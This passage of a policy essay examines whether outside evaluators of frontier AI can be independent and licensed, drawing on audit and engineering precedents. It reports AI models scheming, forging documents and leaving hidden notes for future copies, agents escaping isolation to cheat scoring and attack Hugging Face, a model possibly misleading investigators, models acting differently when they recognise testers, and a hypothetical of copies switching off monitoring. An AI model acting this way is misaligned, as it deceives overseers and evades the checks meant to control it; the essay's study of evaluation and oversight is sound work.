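Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more official backing. They propose accreditation, an "auditor of auditors", and AI Assurance Levels, a scale that runs from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then see how much examination supported a favourable conclusion. Developers would still hire the auditors, though on standard terms.

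Anthropic has made some of the most detailed proposals, and would itself be subject to them. In 2024 it argued for third-party testing but wanted to experiment before anyone fixed the rules. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay comparing AI models to aircraft and calling for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay, as quoted in the July committee analysis of SB 813, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly and give it their most capable models, an unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to its questions.

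The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the resulting review and state in it whether the evidence was adequate, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's main claims. Apart from confidential information, evaluators could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. This would give them much more freedom to speak than the Illinois law does. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, so the plan would protect the evaluator's current report more than its chances of being hired again.

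A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, addresses that problem with a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers. Auditors would then be less likely to lose future work because of an adverse finding. The effect would depend on details such as whether a developer could reject the clearinghouse's choice. A developer that could do so repeatedly, without giving reasons, could choose its own auditor by elimination. Assignment alone might also achieve less than the full set of reforms did in Gujarat.

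Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the AI industry. Industry funding would not necessarily make such a body defer to developers. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB but cannot withhold the money when they dislike an inspection. A body that relied on voluntary contributions from a few developers would be in a weaker position than the auditors in Gujarat, who had hundreds of possible clients.

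Governments could also evaluate models themselves. Public employees don't depend on a developer for repeat business, but they still need its cooperation when testing is voluntary. One example is the review process for new frontier models that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, which Latham & Watkins describes as voluntary. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf.

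The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models takes the more usual approach. Developers that sign it agree to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. If that happens often, the shortage of evaluators will limit how many models get an outside evaluation.

### What each scheme controls

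The table covers schemes that governments have enacted or started, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators.

| Scheme | Entry | Conduct | Discipline | Choice of auditor | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration, no exam | Conflict rules; separate route for accountants | Removal from the register | Audited company chooses | Audited company may pay | Not required |
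| California SB 813 | Optional official title | Criteria due by 2028 | Loss of the title | Assessed company chooses | Assessed company may pay, whatever the result | Verifier reports its methods to the state, not its findings |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", no register | No shared financial interest | No body to discipline auditors | Developer chooses | Developer may pay, whatever the result | Developer publishes a redacted report |
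| Virginia HB 797 | Study of possible licensing | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No licence or register | Independence from employer and vendor | No body to discipline auditors | Employer or vendor chooses | Employer or vendor pays | Employer posts a summary |
| UK consortium | Voluntary register likely | Voluntary code due in 2027 | Not settled | Client chooses | Client pays | No rule planned so far |
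| AI Evaluator Forum | Open to any evaluator | Voluntary conditions | None beyond colleagues' disapproval | Developer chooses | No reward may depend on findings | Evaluator controls the content |

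## How free are AI evaluators to contradict the developers they examine?

Until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, evaluators in the United States mostly need a frontier developer's agreement to get access. They have still publicly contradicted developers several times, although they had no licence to give them standing and no professional code requiring them to do so. But the developers decided much of what these evaluators could see, how long they had and what evidence they could publish.

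### What developers control

An evaluator that falls out with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google loses access to a large part of what there is to study, whereas a large accountancy firm that loses a client has thousands of others. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

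Some of the terms under which evaluators work with developers are public. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this and said it was not true of its other reports. The 2026 agreements gave developers the narrower power to redact non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions Anthropic made and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

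Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. In early 2026, Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. Apollo gave no formal assessment, which Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests. Anthropic still released the model, since nothing required Apollo's approval.

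Developers are also attractive employers, partly because they can pay in shares, which a non-profit evaluator cannot offer. Some people move from developers to evaluators, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Such a person has probably given up income to do independent work, but may still have friends at the old company and shares in it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

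### Disagreements that reached the public

Apollo Research gave the bluntest public advice in May 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. It did so because the model schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach a goal. In the tests, the model tried to write self-spreading software, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

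Anthropic quoted Apollo's advice in its system card, but did not say there whether it had paid Apollo. It released a later version of the model, saying it had largely fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo's warning may not have prompted the fix. Still, Anthropic could have left the advice out of the system card if it had wanted to hide it.

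METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 was milder, but it revealed something the public could not have discovered alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version of the risk report, which made this claim less confidently. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

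METR had unusually good access for this work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but used free tokens (the units in which companies measure and sell model use), mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence where an evaluator could lean towards the developer without noticing.

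The review probably had little effect on the decisions it examined. METR published it on 5 November, but it covered the models of mid-July. METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had already published, whereas a financial auditor can withhold an opinion before a company files its accounts.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's other prominent work of 2026 was an investigation of an incident at OpenAI. In July, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They looked for ways to cheat the scoring system, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

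*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) details the terms on which OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but over six days on its premises they used roughly $400,000 worth of free model time.

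OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation excluded the subjects on which OpenAI had most to lose: its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes.

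The investigators could publish the main terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

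Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This is a rare first-hand account of the pressure that sociologists study as client capture. The motive went beyond self-interest. An investigator who cares about safety may soften a report because outsiders will learn more over the years if developers keep letting them in.

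The developer's tools could also have influenced the findings. The investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

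The investigators' criticism changed what OpenAI gave them. The original plan was two days on site with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which they think contain over 90 per cent of what the agents did on their main message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

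METR wants outside investigators to have broader access than this, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Work | Who paid | Who controlled publication | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4 | Not stated in the system card | Anthropic, in its own system card | Released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem |
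| METR on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | No payment from Anthropic, which supplied free tokens | METR wrote it; Anthropic could redact non-public information | No known change to the August report |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | No payment from OpenAI, which supplied about $400,000 in model time | The investigators wrote it; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Supplied much more data after criticism |

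These cases show that evaluators do not need a licence to say things a developer would rather not hear. They do not show how often evaluators stay quiet, because nobody can count disagreements that never became public. An evaluator might drop a criticism during drafting, or a developer might fix the problem before publication. A developer that admits no evaluators has no disagreements on its record, so it looks better than one that invites criticism and publishes it.

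### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. This would relieve the pressure of short testing periods, since evaluators could watch a model develop over months.

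The evaluators would have a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a proposal that starts by reserving the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards, the law professor, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical.

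Chiodo's objection goes too far. Some details of a model's training or safeguards would help attackers, and an evaluator who insisted on publishing everything would probably be shown much less. Edwards's point is harder to answer. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence on research speed because it could accelerate other developers. That is a safety reason if a faster race is dangerous, but a company would also want to keep such evidence from its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. An independent official with access to the full text could at least judge whether each redaction was justified.

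Chiodo and Edwards also fear that evaluators who work beside a developer's staff will come to see things as the staff do. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside some banks, but that precedent partly supports his critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. Bank supervisors also have legal powers and a public salary, which an evaluator at Anthropic lacks unless a law provides them.

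However, an outsider with no friends at the company may be more willing to criticise it but see too little of its work to find the problems. METR would not have known about the private version of Anthropic's risk report if it had stayed outside. One compromise is to rotate the people on site and have colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions, though few evaluation organisations have enough staff to do this easily.

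Anthropic has begun to carry out the plan. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

The Accenture arrangement raises the payment problem again. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude with clients. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled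 way to fund them.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal-style legislation on frontier AI, including one on embedded evaluators and a separate one on testing and auditing. By then Anthropic and other companies had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Moving from a pledge to a law would matter a great deal for independence, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement after a critical report, whereas a statute could require it to keep an evaluator on site whatever the evaluator had published.

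### The dispute over METR

Developers name METR more often than any other evaluator, so its independence has attracted the most scrutiny. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

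Curi reports similar complaints about METR's investigation of OpenAI. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. Under the SEC's rules, an accounting firm generally loses its independence if the spouse of someone on the audit team sits on the client's board during the engagement. On METR's account, the investigation would not clearly have broken an equivalent rule, but the rule would bar the same investigator from leading another investigation of OpenAI.

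Other critics point to METR's links with effective altruism and suspect evaluators from that movement of exaggerating catastrophic risks. Critics of METR's friendships instead suspect it of being too kind to developers. These biases would push its findings in opposite directions, but they would not necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator might be too alarmed about AI in general and too trusting of particular people who build it.

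METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers. This is a substantial answer, but it does not address friendships, shared offices or the need for continued access. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right that these people have the skills, so a strict ban on personal ties could leave frontier developers with evaluators who don't understand their work.

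METR's findings are some evidence against the claim that it simply approves what Anthropic does. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it also exposed a difference between the company's public and private accounts, which an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have had a reason to leave out. One review does not show how METR would behave if it thought Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

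### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because it also creates an audit market with a few very large clients. Its strictest rules apply to about two dozen online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Some companies own several of these services. Each year, the owner must choose and pay an independent auditor to check whether the service meets its duties under the Act.

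*Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned, when the Act was still a draft, that this arrangement could lead to capture. With so few platforms buying audits, each would have considerable economic power over the auditors. An auditor who upset one platform could not easily find another client of the same size. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, where there are even fewer clients and a specialist evaluator may do no other kind of work.

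The final law bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, providing related non-audit services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give auditors access to the relevant data and premises, and send the full audit report to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine the platform. The public version of the report may be redacted. Auditors need proven expertise and objectivity, but the law does not create a special licence for them.

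In the first round of reports, which appeared in late 2024, auditors commonly gave negative overall opinions of the platforms that had chosen and paid them, as the auditor of X, formerly Twitter, did. This is only limited evidence against Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, because an overall opinion must be negative if the auditor finds that the platform has broken even one of the obligations examined. An auditor could fail a platform over a missing detail in its terms of service while accepting its account of how it protects teenagers.

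Capture is more likely to affect judgments of that second kind. Some of the Act's duties are precise, such as keeping a public database of advertisements, and even a lenient auditor would struggle to overlook a missing database. Others require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health. An auditor checking these duties may start from benchmarks the platform supplied and find that the platform has met them. Counting negative opinions cannot show whether the auditor should have challenged the benchmarks.

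The European audits suggest that an examiner can report clear breaches by a powerful client when the law guarantees access and a regulator reads the full report. They provide much less reassurance about open-ended judgments of risk, which are the most important part of an AI evaluator's work.

### Which pressures a licence could relieve

A licence would help most with personal conflicts of interest. A licensing board could require evaluators to disclose marriages, friendships, shares and recent employment, and to stay out of assessments where these ties were too close. It could also make them wait before taking a job with a developer they had examined. But the field is so small that disqualifying everyone with a friend at a frontier developer might leave few licensees, so the board would probably have to allow some disclosed ties.

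Professional rules could also help evaluators resist bad terms. A board could forbid its licensees to express confidence in a model after only a few days of testing, or to sign a contract that stopped them from disclosing redactions. METR and Apollo have already negotiated or insisted on some of these protections themselves. The rules would help a newcomer, or a consultancy that needs the developer's fee, more, because the developer could not find another licensed firm willing to accept the forbidden terms. But if no law required a licensed evaluator's opinion, the developer could hire an unlicensed evaluator or go without an evaluation.

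A licence would not increase the number of frontier developers, give evaluators a legal right of access to them, or fund the work. Those problems call for other measures, such as compulsory access, public or pooled money, and central assignment of evaluators to developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself has proposed a version of central assignment to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

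The threat of losing a licence would also do little to ease the fear Wijk and colleagues described, that a harsh report would make developers less willing to invite investigators after the next incident. Even an investigator with a secure licence and no hope of a job at OpenAI could have this fear. Investigators would have much less reason for it if developers had to admit them after every serious incident, as American airlines must after a crash.

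## Is there enough agreed knowledge to license AI evaluators?

A licensing board could bar evaluators from owning shares in a developer even if the board didn't know how AI models behave. It would need to know much more to test candidates' competence or punish a careless evaluation. Evaluators agree far less about what competent work requires than accountants or engineers do in their own fields, and evaluators' mistakes about the most serious risks may stay hidden for years.

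### What an examining board has to know

Licensing boards usually decide what to test by asking practitioners what competent work requires. When NCEES, the council that writes America's national engineering exams, began revising its civil engineering exam in 2019, it gathered experts to help design a survey asking practising engineers how important each topic was for competent work. A second committee turned the answers into an outline for the questions. According to ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations*, the council generally updates its outlines every five to seven years. The method works because experienced civil engineers mostly agree on what a beginner should know.

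A licensing board also needs agreed methods to discipline evaluators. Without them, it can judge evaluators only by what their colleagues usually do, so it cannot fairly tell incompetence from an unpopular opinion. A legislature can license an occupation anyway, as West Virginia did with medicine while leading doctors still endorsed bleeding, but the board will then enforce whatever established practitioners believe.

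Two careful evaluators can test the same model and get different answers. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing models, measured whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. A board comparing two evaluators' conflicting reports on one model might find that both had worked carefully but phrased their questions differently.

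### What practitioners agree on

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who agreed that the purpose of AI assurance is to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. The interviewees also agreed that the work takes technical skill, knowledge of the law and experience of managing risk. But their descriptions of the work differed so much that Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities. The interviewees also disagreed about how to use the word "audit". Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve it for examinations with defined standards and consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

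Frontier models make agreement harder because the work of evaluating them keeps changing. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who qualified by testing chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to test agents.

Existing standards tend to cover whether a company has a process, and seldom how good the process is. An AI auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". An exam based on such a standard would test whether candidates could check that a company has the required documents.

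Interviewees also disagreed about who should run a certification scheme, and many suggested their own organisation. Some doubted that experienced people would get certified. If they didn't, a certificate might come to suggest inexperience. A compulsory licence would solve that problem, but it would make a badly designed exam much more harmful, because every evaluator would have to pass it.

Fifteen interviews cannot show what the whole field thinks, and some of the interviewees sell training or certificates. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification "tracks" rather than concluding that the field should wait. With tracks in, for example, technical testing or legal assessment, a board could begin where methods are most settled. In a track on testing models' hacking abilities, the board could check whether candidates notice when a model has failed only because they set up the test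 badly. It would be much harder to design a track on judging whether a model would undermine its developer's control.

### The case for waiting

The California Chamber of Commerce cited the lack of standards to oppose even a register of AI auditors. At a state senate hearing in July 2025, it called AB 1405 "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors' quality. Without them, it said, a register would encourage poor audits and create distrust. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing. Many of the Chamber's members could face these audits, so it had reasons to want delay regardless of the state of the field.

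The British government wants an AI assurance profession, which makes its view that a regulated body may be premature harder to dismiss. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. An evaluator who distrusts such a tool can now refuse to use it, but refusing would become risky if a licensing board made the tool part of accepted practice.

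Some scholars want strict liability for rating agencies and similar examiners in financial markets, which would make them pay for the harm when they wrongly approve a client, even if they took reasonable care. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026), a law professor in Frankfurt, argues that this would suit AI badly because AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, whereas financial auditors agree on the meaning of terms like "going concern". AI examiners who could not predict what a court would count as an error would protect themselves by monitoring too much and recommending needless precautions.

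Even when the danger is a catastrophe, evaluators who raise an alarm about every model do not help a regulator decide which one to stop. The same reasoning counts against a board that would withdraw a licence whenever a conclusion turned out to be wrong. It does not rule out every kind of official recognition, and Langenbucher herself supports accreditation and independence rules for those who examine AI.

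### Models that recognise the examiner

An evaluator's identity can also affect the results. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe the experiments behind Transluce's finding that models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. They gave two Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models could see each user's name, email address and occupation, much as they would in everyday use of Anthropic's programming tool.

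In one task, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic.

Another task used requests close to the line between harmless and harmful, as red-teamers do. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a request as suspicious when it came from Askell than from an ordinary user, and 14 points more likely when it came from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI. So a safeguard test could give noticeably different results under these two names.

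Models other than Claude also showed the effect. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. The difference was statistically clear in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent of cases, so an evaluator reading their reasoning would usually find no sign of the effect.

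These shifts are mostly small, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. They matter for licensing because a board would have to say how to test a model that may recognise the tester, and nobody knows how. Many tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real people. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that such sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A public register of licensed evaluators might make recognition slightly more likely, since future models could learn the names on it.

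### The licence few software engineers wanted

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license them, and its engineering board asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define an exam. When an ACM panel asked what the licence was for, the board's representatives said it was to assure public safety.

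The panel concluded that no exam could do that. Programmers had no equivalent of a building code, or even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program's design was structurally sound. Some panel members wanted to help anyway, because they expected states to license software engineers with or without the ACM. Others hoped that licensing would make the field mature, and a contributor to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, argued that it had a good record of doing so. But *Not Now, Not Like This*, another article in the magazine, reports that most of the panel feared the ACM's involvement would "lull people into thinking we do know how" to keep the public safe.

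The ACM's council sided with the majority in May 1999 and called licensing premature. In June 2000 it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing, according to Communications of the ACM.

A later ACM task force, led by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, looked at how the exam would work in practice and reported its findings in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Legal challenges from people who had lost marks on subjective questions had led the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions with one demonstrably right answer. Updating an exam typically took three years.

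An exam for AI evaluators could face the same legal trouble. The most useful question might require candidates to read an ambiguous safety case and say what would change their minds, but a candidate who failed could sue over the marking. A multiple-choice exam would be easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't test most of the judgment the public needs.

The software exam was introduced in 2013. Laplante had predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by then, and probably all states within a few years. The exam had 81 candidates in its first five sittings. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, while 317 took the chemical engineering exam for the first time, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES discontinued the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

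This history gives only limited support for waiting. The engineering and computing bodies behind the exam did eventually agree on enough to write it, so it probably didn't end for lack of agreed knowledge. Hardly anyone needed the licence, because the exemption for companies' own engineers covered most people who wrote safety-critical software. An official at NCEES told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam when state boards aren't regulating their work. If Illinois required the auditors who do its compulsory audits to hold a licence, evaluators would have a strong reason to take the licensing exam, whether or not it tested anything useful.

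### Can evaluators borrow their rules from auditors?

Defenders of licensing can answer that a profession needs rules for handling evidence as well as methods for producing it, and that auditors already have such rules. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past financial accounts. It requires practitioners to be competent, sceptical and independent of the organisation responsible for what they examine. They must gather enough evidence and measure it against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

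The standard also requires practitioners to state how strong their conclusion is. "Reasonable assurance" is a positive opinion that the claim is right, while "limited assurance" means only that they noticed nothing to suggest it is materially wrong. An AI evaluator who had a few days with a model could give limited assurance, and readers would know to rely on it less. These rules are the same whether the practitioner is examining a factory's emissions or a language model, so a board could enforce them now.

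Brown admits that the criteria for judging AI systems are largely missing. An auditor can check whether a hiring tool selects men and women at rates within a stated margin of each other, but not whether the tool is "fair". Nobody has yet devised a comparable test for the claim that a model would not undermine human control. Evidence is also a problem, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and no rule sets how many answers are enough.

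Brown's example shows both the value and the limits of borrowed rules. The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as the benchmark for its audits of large online platforms. Auditors could check whether a platform met procedural duties, such as having a process for managing risk. But they had few criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each audit firm devised its own. Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, trains auditors and lobbied for the Commission's approach, so he has an interest in calling that approach a success. His account of the missing criteria is more persuasive because it does not serve that interest.

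A permanent standards board could supply criteria as the field develops them. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed standards for AI can be worse than useless because they go out of date quickly. They say a standard written for ChatGPT at its launch would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023. Their board would revise its standards continually and consult the public as well as developers, auditors and governments. It would also promote audits of how companies train models and whether their staff take safety seriously, since some dangers don't show in the finished product.

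This is a better plan than an exam that changes every five years. After the Transluce finding, for example, a board could tell evaluators within weeks to repeat important tests under several identities. But the board can only pass on what researchers have learned, and whoever discovers a new problem will often be departing from the current standard.

### When a mistake may never come to light

Financial auditors eventually find out about many of their mistakes. When a company goes bankrupt, anyone can check whether its auditor warned that it might not survive the year. A regulator that oversees thousands of companies sees many failures and can learn which warning signs auditors missed.

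Nobody can learn about catastrophes from AI in this way. Let c be the chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe in a given year, and suppose for simplicity that c stays the same. The chance of n years without one is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

If an optimistic evaluator puts c at 1 in 1,000 and a pessimistic one puts it at 1 in 100, the tenfold difference could easily decide whether a government allows a release. But the chance of ten quiet years is about 99 per cent if the optimist is right and still about 90 per cent if the pessimist is. A quiet decade is therefore by far the most likely outcome in either case, and it would make the pessimist look like an alarmist even if the pessimist's estimate was correct.

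A board that judged evaluators by results would therefore tend to punish accurate warnings, so in practice it would have to judge them by procedure. It would ask whether they ran the accepted tests, kept proper records and stated their limits. These requirements are reasonable, but an evaluator can meet them all and still miss the danger.

Courts have disagreed about how much checking a product certifier must do. PIP, a French company, filled the breast implants it sold with cheap industrial silicone. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess whether the implants met European rules, and TÜV approved them. According to Langenbucher, Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had done its duty, because it was entitled to rely on PIP's documents and did not have to make surprise visits. French courts found TÜV negligent for the same work. By the time the EU required certifiers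 to make unannounced inspections, thousands of women had received the implants.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing in general tends to become procedural because outsiders can rarely observe how good an audit is. Auditors and regulators come to define a good audit as one that follows the accepted steps. Auditors examine a company's control systems more than the activity they are meant to control, and companies reorganise themselves to be easy to audit. The resulting audits can reassure the public without telling it much. Power drew mostly on British experience, and some audits are more informative, as the back-checks in Gujarat showed. His argument applies most strongly where nobody can repeat the measurement.

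Suppose the profession has approved twelve tests, each of which examines one copy of a model at a time. An evaluator runs them as the board prescribes and finds nothing alarming. The developer then sets thousands of copies to work on a shared project, and together they find a way to switch off the monitoring, which no single copy had managed. At a hearing, the evaluator can show complete records of the tests and will probably keep the licence.

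Suppose a second evaluator had worried about groups of copies, spent a week improvising a test, and advised against release even though the results were ambiguous. If the developer had taken the advice, it would have lost money, and nobody would know what the copies might have done because they would never have worked together. The developer could then file a complaint. The board would find an unapproved method and the warning in the evaluator's file, and little evidence in the evaluator's favour.

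Something like this danger appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. There was an earlier example in early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to pursue plans with many steps. People had assumed that models which only produced text could not carry out long projects. Manheim and colleagues, who give this example, say no internal audit had tested for this because the risk seemed speculative.

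Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside team that later became METR tested whether an early version could act on its own. The team used a simple program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The model did poorly. No standard required the test, and a profession that had fixed its list of tests the year before would probably have left it out.

A board could reward evaluators for finding problems by giving candidates a model with a planted flaw, so the exam would have a right answer without being multiple choice. Anthropic researchers did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), when they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had the least access to the model and its training data. The board could also score licensees' predictions about small,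 frequent failures, such as whether users will get past a safeguard within a month of release. Neither method would show who is right about catastrophes, since examiners can plant only the flaws they think of, and skill at predicting small failures may not extend to large ones.

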